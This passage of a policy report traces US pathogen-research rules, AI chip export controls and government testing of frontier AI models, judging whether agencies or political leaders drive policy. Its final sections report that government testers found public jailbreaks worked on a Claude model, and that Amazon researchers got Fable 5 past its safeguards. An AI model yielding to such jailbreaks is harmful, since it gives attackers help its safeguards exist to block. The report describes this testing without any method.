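| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Bioterrorism act, 2002, and select agent rules | Statute and agency rules | Congress, then the health and agriculture departments | In force |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Government policy on funded research | Several agencies, using scientists' proposals | Replaced in July 2026 |
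| Laboratory lapses, 2014 | Funding pause, 2014 | White House instruction | OSTP and the health department | Ended in December 2017 |
| Laboratory lapses, 2014 | Review framework, 2017 | Agency policy | Health department, from OSTP guidance | Replaced in July 2026 |
| COVID-19 | Pathogen provisions of the PREVENT Pandemics Act, 2022 | Statute, addressed mainly to OSTP | Congress | In force |
| COVID-19 | Policy of May 2024 | Government policy on funded research | OSTP | Never took effect. Trump told OSTP to revise or replace it the day before it was due to |
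| COVID-19 | Order of May 2025 and ban of July 2026 | Executive order and funding conditions | White House | Funding suspended, with the new review system due |

Both statutes survived, but only the 2002 act sets the duties themselves; the 2022 act specifies only who must write a policy. Biden's OSTP wrote a policy under the 2022 act, and Trump's OSTP cited the same section as its authority to replace that policy. Because the 2022 act leaves the content to the White House, it gives researchers little more stability than an executive order.

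A policy does not always need a statute to last. The 2012 policy lasted 14 years, and NIH's genetic engineering guidelines have lasted half a century. For most of that time, few politicians cared about either. After COVID-19, research on dangerous pathogens divided the parties, and policies that any president could change became much less secure.

### Security agencies or experts in general

Several theories about why agencies govern apply as well to NIH as to the NSA. NIH had the specialists, the routines and the time, and between 1976 and 2011 political leaders rarely interfered with how it judged experiments. Those years support the common account if it is about expert agencies of any kind, not just security agencies.

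Glennon's explanation, that security officials exaggerate threats to avoid blame, fits NIH much less well. A research funder has reason to play down dangers, because it gets credit for discoveries and the scientists it depends on lose money when it forbids research. Leaders who intervened after a shock therefore tended to restrict NIH, whereas they gave the NSA more power after the attacks of 2001. The NSA's experience after 1974 and 2013 suggests that the type of agency matters less than whether people blame it for the last crisis or expect it to prevent the next one.

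NIH was also easier to overrule than the generals who resisted Obama on nuclear weapons, at least after the pandemic had damaged public trust in it. Trump could also choose its director, and he picked Jay Bhattacharya, who had been on the board of the campaign group Biosafety Now and had supported Paul's bill. When the ban came out, Bhattacharya welcomed it in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Krasner's argument about appointments is strongest here, since NIH's leadership had defended such research 15 years earlier.

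Security agencies have gained some influence. Under the 2026 policy, the Director of National Intelligence helps to list the foreign institutions that may not receive funding, and intelligence and defence agencies can give information to the review body. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) compared biotechnology with aerospace and cryptography and found that as a technology matures, the state consistently tries to keep researchers and companies from spreading knowledge to foreign adversaries. Rivalry with China could explain the restrictions on foreign research even if there had been no laboratory accident. But the president's office has the final say over every agency's plan for carrying out the policy, so power has mainly moved from NIH to the White House.

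### Verdict

1. *Agencies originate policy in quiet periods: fails.* Civilian officials and scientific advisers produced the dual-use policy, and the White House led the changes of 2017, 2024 and 2025. A version of the prediction that covered all expert agencies would fit the years before 2014 but not those since.

2. *Leaders' interventions cluster after crises: mixed.* The 2002 act and the 2014 pause came within months of the events behind them. The 2022 act came almost three years after the pandemic began, though people were still dying of COVID-19, and the 2025 order came after more than five.

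3. *The interventions change the course: holds.* The pause and the ban both stopped research that NIH had chosen to fund. The 2002 act is the main exception, because the Justice Department had already asked for much of it.

4. *The resulting institutions last: mixed.* The select agent program has lasted for more than two decades, and the 2017 framework survived a change of party before its replacement. The pause ended after three years and the 2024 policy never took effect. The 2022 act has survived one change of party, but the policy made under it has not, and the ban has yet to face one.

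## Export controls on AI chips, 2018 to 2026

If security agencies make policy between crises anywhere, they should do so in export controls on AI chips. BIS can forbid a sale by any company, whereas NIH could only attach conditions to its own grants, and wilful violations of BIS rules are crimes. BIS also has specialist staff and confidential files, and no crisis disrupted its work on AI chips until October 2026.

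Most of the chips in dispute come from Nvidia, an American company whose processors train and run most large AI models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that exports fund research and keep foreigners dependent on American technology, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). China hawks in Congress fear that exporting the best chips would strengthen China's armed forces.

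### How an application becomes a licence

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS and names the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. BIS sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval, refusal or conditions. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce official, decides after hearing the others. Any department can appeal that decision to a panel of assistant secretaries, who vote on it. Further appeals go to cabinet secretaries and then to the president. These steps come from a 1995 executive order, which allows 90 days to settle a case or refer it to the president.

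Presidents can also intervene well before any appeal, by changing the standard that officials apply to license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an application unless there is a special reason to approve it, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application individually. Switching from one standard to the other can affect hundreds of thousands of chips, even if no decision is appealed.

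BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to receive some or all American technology. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). A majority can add a company, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so in practice it can hold up a listing that other departments want.

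### From emergency powers to chip limits

The previous export control law lapsed in 2001, and until 2018 presidents kept its regulations in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. Congress ended this arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date and was part of the annual defence bill that Trump signed in August 2018. Members of both parties were worried about China acquiring American technology, but no sudden event prompted the law.

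On 7 October 2022, BIS imposed the first broad limits on AI chips by requiring licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. The strategy probably came from White House staff, although BIS has not said who first proposed the rule. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

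The 2022 rule covered powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia soon sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The A800, one of the chips with slower connections, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the new main limit of 4,800. BIS also set lower limits for chips with high performance relative to their area.

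The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then began updating the controls regularly. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reported that updates were likely at least once a year. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that in December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. The next month, BIS changed the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presented the change as a response to requests from the public. This detailed, little-noticed rule-making fits the common account of what an agency does in quiet years.

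### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published a much more ambitious rule on the "diffusion" of AI. By most accounts, White House staff had led the work. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

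Companies had until 15 May to comply with the AI Diffusion rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump appointee who runs the bureau, told its officials not to enforce it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the announcement coincided with Trump's trip to the Middle East, where American executives were seeking AI deals.

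BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. In the meantime, it was unclear from the regulations which requirements BIS was enforcing. In mid-2026 BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted in *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* (The Independent, Uganda), argued that such subsidiaries had very probably been buying restricted chips legally and on a large scale.

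### Trump's decisions on the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. The chip had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which BIS would have controlled a chip of its size. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. Huang lobbied Trump, and in July the company announced that it would get the licences. In August Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

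Other controls became part of trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. In November, after talks with China, it suspended the extension for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Huang and Trump had discussed the sales "more than a dozen times". Five weeks later, BIS issued a rule replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the H200's level. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026)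 concluded that the rule essentially codified what Trump had posted.

The government was to receive 25 per cent, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration therefore decided to route the chips, which come from Taiwan, through the United States on their way to China and charge a tariff when they entered the U.S. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had described the arrangement to lawmakers. According to Meeks, quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Trump personally negotiated the government's cut with Huang.

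Officials still had to agree on the licence conditions. On a call in January 2026, Teter told more than a dozen of them that he had been in a meeting with Trump about the sales and that "he wants this to go fast", according to a Semafor report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Nvidia objected to a requirement that sellers find out who a buyer's cloud customers were. Kessler gave Teter the draft conditions, and Nvidia got edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the intended Chinese buyers, according to a committee summary in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is not clear whether BIS accepted any of the edits. The Commerce Department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants and that the final conditions protected national security.

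### The licensing records

Export licences are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish the licensing records for AI chips bound for China. The records covered December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Companies had applied to sell about 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

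BIS therefore approved about a quarter of the chips requested. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that BIS refused more than 1.1 million chips for ByteDance and Alibaba data centres in South-East Asia. Officials seem to have used some discretion within the policy Trump had set, but a year earlier they would have been expected to refuse nearly all of these applications.

Four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies received 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. McGuire doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review. HeadTopics reports that the Pentagon listed three of the four only after BIS had approved their chips, which somewhat weakens this criticism. The companies' applications all described the risk of diversion as low, according to Dhar in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*.

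Few of the chips reached China. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived by mid-May, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia later stopped the shipments.

The records also show a weakness in fire-alarm oversight of export controls. A company that loses a licence will complain, but one that receives a licence has no reason to, and outsiders who might object do not know it was granted. Complaints therefore push mostly towards looser controls. Congress learned what BIS had approved only because a committee sought the information.

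### Megaspeed: a crisis in progress

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some of them to China. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed directors to do so, according to Lau and colleagues.

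The report of 29 October counts here as the start of a crisis, for the same reason as the surveillance disclosures of 1974 and 2013. Some of the harm is still only alleged, although Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

The affair exposed a long dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. "But Commerce has the pen," he added, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Axios reported that Kessler had told other officials the decision was Lutnick's, and that Lutnick had resisted because he feared worsening trade tensions with China. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over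 Nvidia Customer* relays the Axios report and includes Commerce's denial that the two secretaries had a confrontation.

BIS investigators had been pursuing the company while the department's leaders held off on listing it. According to the *Times*, the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the investigators. A person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

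### The rule of 16 November

Eighteen days after the *Times* report, BIS issued a rule on "remote access", which means renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. Chinese companies had used it to train AI models on chips they could not import. The rule requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. A data centre that already provides that much has 90 days to get a licence.

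The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates and, unless the buyer is American-owned, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). It formally repealed the diffusion rule.

BIS had the licensing power but lost on this subject. Its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called it unprecedented for the bureau to distance itself from its own rule, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*.

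The idea probably predated the crisis. The document ran to 132 pages, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) called it "long-awaited". BIS had supported a bill to let it control remote access. Like the officials in Kingdon's study, the rule's supporters seem to have had a proposal ready when the chance came.

That bill could now make the rule harder to defend in court. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and Congress has not passed the bill. It is therefore unclear whether the 2018 act authorises the whole rule, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The rule still had early effects. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports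 of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

### The Entity List, the hearings and the defence act

On 23 November, hours after Huang's reinstatement, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but made no finding that diversion had taken place. McGuire argued that the listing lacked the usual wording to cover foreign-made products. A BIS spokesman rejected this and said any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

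House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and Teter for nine and a half the next day. Meeks said afterwards that nobody at Nvidia was really in charge of export compliance. Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

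Congress is also preparing to legislate through the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to drop from that year's act a proposal to give American buyers priority in purchasing AI chips. This time the leaders of both chambers agreed to include three bills. Tim Scott, the chair of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

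| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, after a period of negotiation with allies |

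As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. The ban on Blackwell sales would put into law a restriction that Trump has repeatedly said he supports, and it appears to leave his H200 decision alone. An earlier version, the OVERWATCH bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would also have required Commerce to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then have blocked a licence by joint resolution. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had used similar waiting periods.

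### Counting the decisions

The table lists ten major decisions, coded for this report. A decision fits the common account if an agency originated it in a quiet period or political leaders originated it after a crisis. The last column counts White House staff as bureaucracy, as Glennon does.

| Date | Decision | Originator | Preceding crisis | Fits? | Fits if White House staff are bureaucracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
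| August 2018 | Export Control Reform Act | Congress | None | No | No |
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips | White House staff (probable) | None | No | Yes |
| October 2023 | Revised limits | Agency | None | Yes | Yes |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment controls | Agency | None | Yes | Yes |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | White House staff (probable) | None | No | Yes |
| April 2025 | H20 restriction | Agency (uncertain) | None | Yes | Yes |
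| May 2025 | Diffusion rule withdrawn | Agency (uncertain) | None | Yes | Yes |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed | President | None | No | No |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | President | None | No | No |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | White House staff and Treasury | Megaspeed disclosures | Yes | No |

Five of the ten decisions fit. If White House staff count as bureaucracy, the total rises to six, because the 2022 limits and the diffusion rule fit but the remote access rule no longer does. Among the nine decisions made in quiet periods, the number that fit rises from four to six.

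The table favors the account by crediting agencies with the H20 restriction and the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, although the public record does not show who first proposed either. It counts agency heads with their agencies unless they acted on a president's instruction. If both proposals came from the White House, agencies originated only two of the nine quiet-period decisions, and those two revised a policy that White House staff had probably started. The table omits the ownership rule of September 2025 and its suspension because they covered far more than chips. Including them would add one decision to each side.

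BIS did not immediately relax its controls on China to suit Trump when he returned to office in 2025. The H20 restriction came three months after his inauguration, and it took his own involvement to reverse it. This seems to fit Krasner's picture of officials who make policy until the president pays attention better than the idea that agencies anticipate what the president wants. The evidence is limited, though, because Trump's appointees already ran Commerce, and he may have wanted the restriction in April, when he was raising tariffs on China.

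### Political control or lobbying

Trump's role can be interpreted in two different ways. One is that an elected president took charge of a policy that officials had allowed to harden. He may have accepted the argument that China would develop its own chips faster if it could not buy American ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had debated the sales for months. The remote access rule of autumn 2026 also supports this view, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed BIS to issue it.

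On the other interpretation, a company's access to the president replaced expert review. Huang made his case to Trump in person many times, and BIS wrote the rule only after Trump had announced the result. While officials were working out the conditions, Nvidia's lawyer reminded them what the president wanted. The New Republic reported that Huang told House members Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project before the approval, though the timing does not prove that the money was given in exchange for it.

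The lobbying interpretation fits the H200 decision better. Reviewers could limit quantities and add conditions, but advising against the policy was no longer likely to succeed. Still, the president may have believed what Nvidia told him. Written advice on the H200 from the Defense, State and Energy Departments before 8 December 2025 would help settle the matter. If they recommended the sales, the charge that lobbying displaced expert review would be much weaker.

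Lutnick may have been doing what he thought the president wanted when Commerce delayed over Megaspeed, rather than simply resisting him. He was Trump's own choice, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a quarrel with China. Bessent claimed the president's authority for the opposite view. He said Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the A100, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. But Trump had approved the much more powerful H200 eleven months earlier. When a president's wishes are this unclear, departments can oppose each other while each claims to act for him.

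### Verdict

1. *Agencies originate policy in quiet periods: fails, narrowly.* Agencies originated at most four of nine decisions. This verdict depends on counting White House staff with the leaders, and Glennon's classification would reverse it.

2. *Leaders' interventions cluster after crises: fails.* Of the six decisions that came from Congress, the president or White House staff, only the remote access rule followed a crisis. The defence act would be another if it passes with the chip provisions.

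3. *The interventions change the course: holds.* The 2022 limits, the H20 and H200 decisions and the remote access rule all changed what companies could sell or rent to Chinese customers. The 2018 act mostly gave an existing system a firmer legal basis.

4. *The resulting institutions last: mixed.* The 2018 act has survived two changes of party with its powers intact, and the core of the 2022 limits has survived one. The diffusion rule never took full effect, and the H20 restriction lasted about three months. The rules of 2026 have not yet faced a change of president.

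## Government testing of frontier AI models since 2023

Congress has never required a company to let the government test an AI model before releasing it. Chip controls rest on the 2018 export law, but model testing grew out of promises, presidential orders and contracts. A new president could change almost all of these alone.

### Promises and a reporting duty

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that outsiders would test their most powerful models for security risks before release. Eight more companies joined that September, but the promises had no legal force.

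No AI disaster preceded government testing of frontier models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Well-known researchers then signed public warnings that such systems could escape human control. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the White House's work on AI, told the Associated Press that Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which added to his concerns. Biden's own staff supplied the policy response, whereas the Pentagon had supplied Reagan's after he watched *WarGames*.

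Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made some of the promises mandatory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and share the results of their safety tests. 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed would take about 117 days to reach that threshold. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth as many operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower.

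The order gave the government no power to stop a release. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The agency's role was to fill in the details of a policy the White House had designed.

### The AI Safety Institute and the 2024 memorandum

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the civilian standards body that had shared responsibility for encryption with the NSA. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House staff. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include the other frontier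 developers.

The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, measuring how much it could help with biology, hacking and software development. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and most worked. Anthropic had already released the model when the results came out in November, and it stayed on sale. Another Anthropic model came off the market in June 2026 because of a much narrower jailbreak.

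In his order, Biden had also told his national security adviser and deputy chief of staff to prepare a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed in October 2024. The memorandum made the institute the companies' main contact for voluntary tests and assigned classified tests to agencies that held the relevant secrets. The NSA would test whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy would cover nuclear and radiological weapons. A month later, the institute set up a task force that included both agencies and the Defense Department. Security agencies got a formal role in testing because the White House assigned it to them.

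### What the change of president removed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended the safety testing requirements.

The institute survived, although Kelly left in February. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign AI. The AI Action Plan, which White House advisers published that July, asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to study Chinese models. That autumn CAISI published a critical assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The October 2024 memorandum also stayed in force for another year and a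 half.

The voluntary tests survived, which fits the continuity between presidents that Glennon described. But the reporting requirement, the only part that was binding on companies, ended within hours of the inauguration.

### CAISI's access, money and powers

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot fine a company or block a release. In May 2026 it gained early access to models from three more developers, as MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reports. NIST also announced a task force of several agencies to assess national security risks before deployment. *US to evaluate upcoming models* calls this a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy.

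*U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a second-hand account from Head Topics, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year. Anthropic raised 6,500 times as much in a single funding round in 2026. The article also reports that a director hired in April 2026 left within days, that a replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST now runs the center as well. The center reportedly stopped publishing assessments in August, and its staff have begun to report informally to a White House office. The government has also renamed it again, with "Super Intelligence" in the new name.

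CAISI has so little money that it probably depends on security agencies for much of what it needs to know about advanced cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. The NSA could therefore have a good deal of influence over it, even though CAISI is a civilian body. But the rapid turnover of directors suggests that political leaders can control the center whenever they choose.

### The Defense Department as a customer

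A large buyer can influence a technology without regulating it. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

Anthropic refused to accept those terms without exceptions. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, explain that the company wanted its contract to forbid using its models for domestic mass surveillance or for controlling autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which no American business had been called before. The label barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models, and contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged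 the label in court.

Political appointees seem to have driven the dispute. Hegseth announced the label himself, in what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls a furious statement, after he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not agree. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive whom Trump had appointed as an under secretary, led the talks for the department. The previous October, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had accused the company of using fear to win regulations that suited it.

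There is little public evidence that career officials wanted the label. They may well have wanted the contract terms, since armed forces do not usually let suppliers decide which lawful missions their products can serve. But losing access to one of the best models was a big sacrifice to make to win that argument, and other parts of the government soon looked for a way round the label. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

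On 5 June Trump made the department's position a general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Since Hegseth is counted as part of his department, a security agency originated this policy and the president adopted it. The policy fits the common account only formally, because the official behind it was a politician with a public grievance.

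### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. The company withheld it from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access first to 12 technology and financial companies, so that they could repair their own systems, and then to about 40 more in consultation with security agencies.

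Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the first senior officials to become alarmed, because attacks using such a model could threaten banks. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, shared his concern and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Officials then discussed reviewing new models before release. eWeek's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* reports that one early version of the proposed review would have let the government see each model but not necessarily block it. It also reports that officials considered roles for the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence.

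Companies influenced the order's terms. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the signed version also added the Commerce Department to the list of bodies to consult.

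*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to lead the design of a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House and other officials. A developer can then volunteer such a model for government testing and help to choose the partners who get it early. Under the order, these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

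A company could tell from its own records whether it had passed the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the 2026 order's threshold is secret, so companies have to ask the government whether they have passed it.

The memorandum of 5 June went further. It rescinded the October 2024 memorandum, which had made CAISI's predecessor the main contact for developers. The new memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department and gives CAISI no task. It directs the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing AI in national security work. These methods cover systems the government uses itself, so they do not remove CAISI from testing commercial models. But the order and the memorandum together moved a good deal of formal authority from a civilian body to the NSA within four days.

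Mythos does not count as a crisis, because nobody had publicly linked it to an attack or a near miss.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its newest Mythos model with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Three days later the government forced both models offline.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. The next day Lutnick phoned Amodei on Trump's instructions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

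Anthropic then received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. When Amodei told Lutnick the letter would have this effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

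The two sides disagree about how much warning came before the White House acted. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks said the administration acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to deal with the problem, and that he denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico, describes about a day of attempts to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning on 12 June came with a 90-minute deadline and that there had been no earlier sign of concern.

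Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. In later tests, the company found that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. These claims come from a company with an interest in restoring its product, though outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter.

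Over the next two weeks Anthropic's engineers worked with officials from CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and the White House. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but failed on the technique that had alarmed the White House.

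The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

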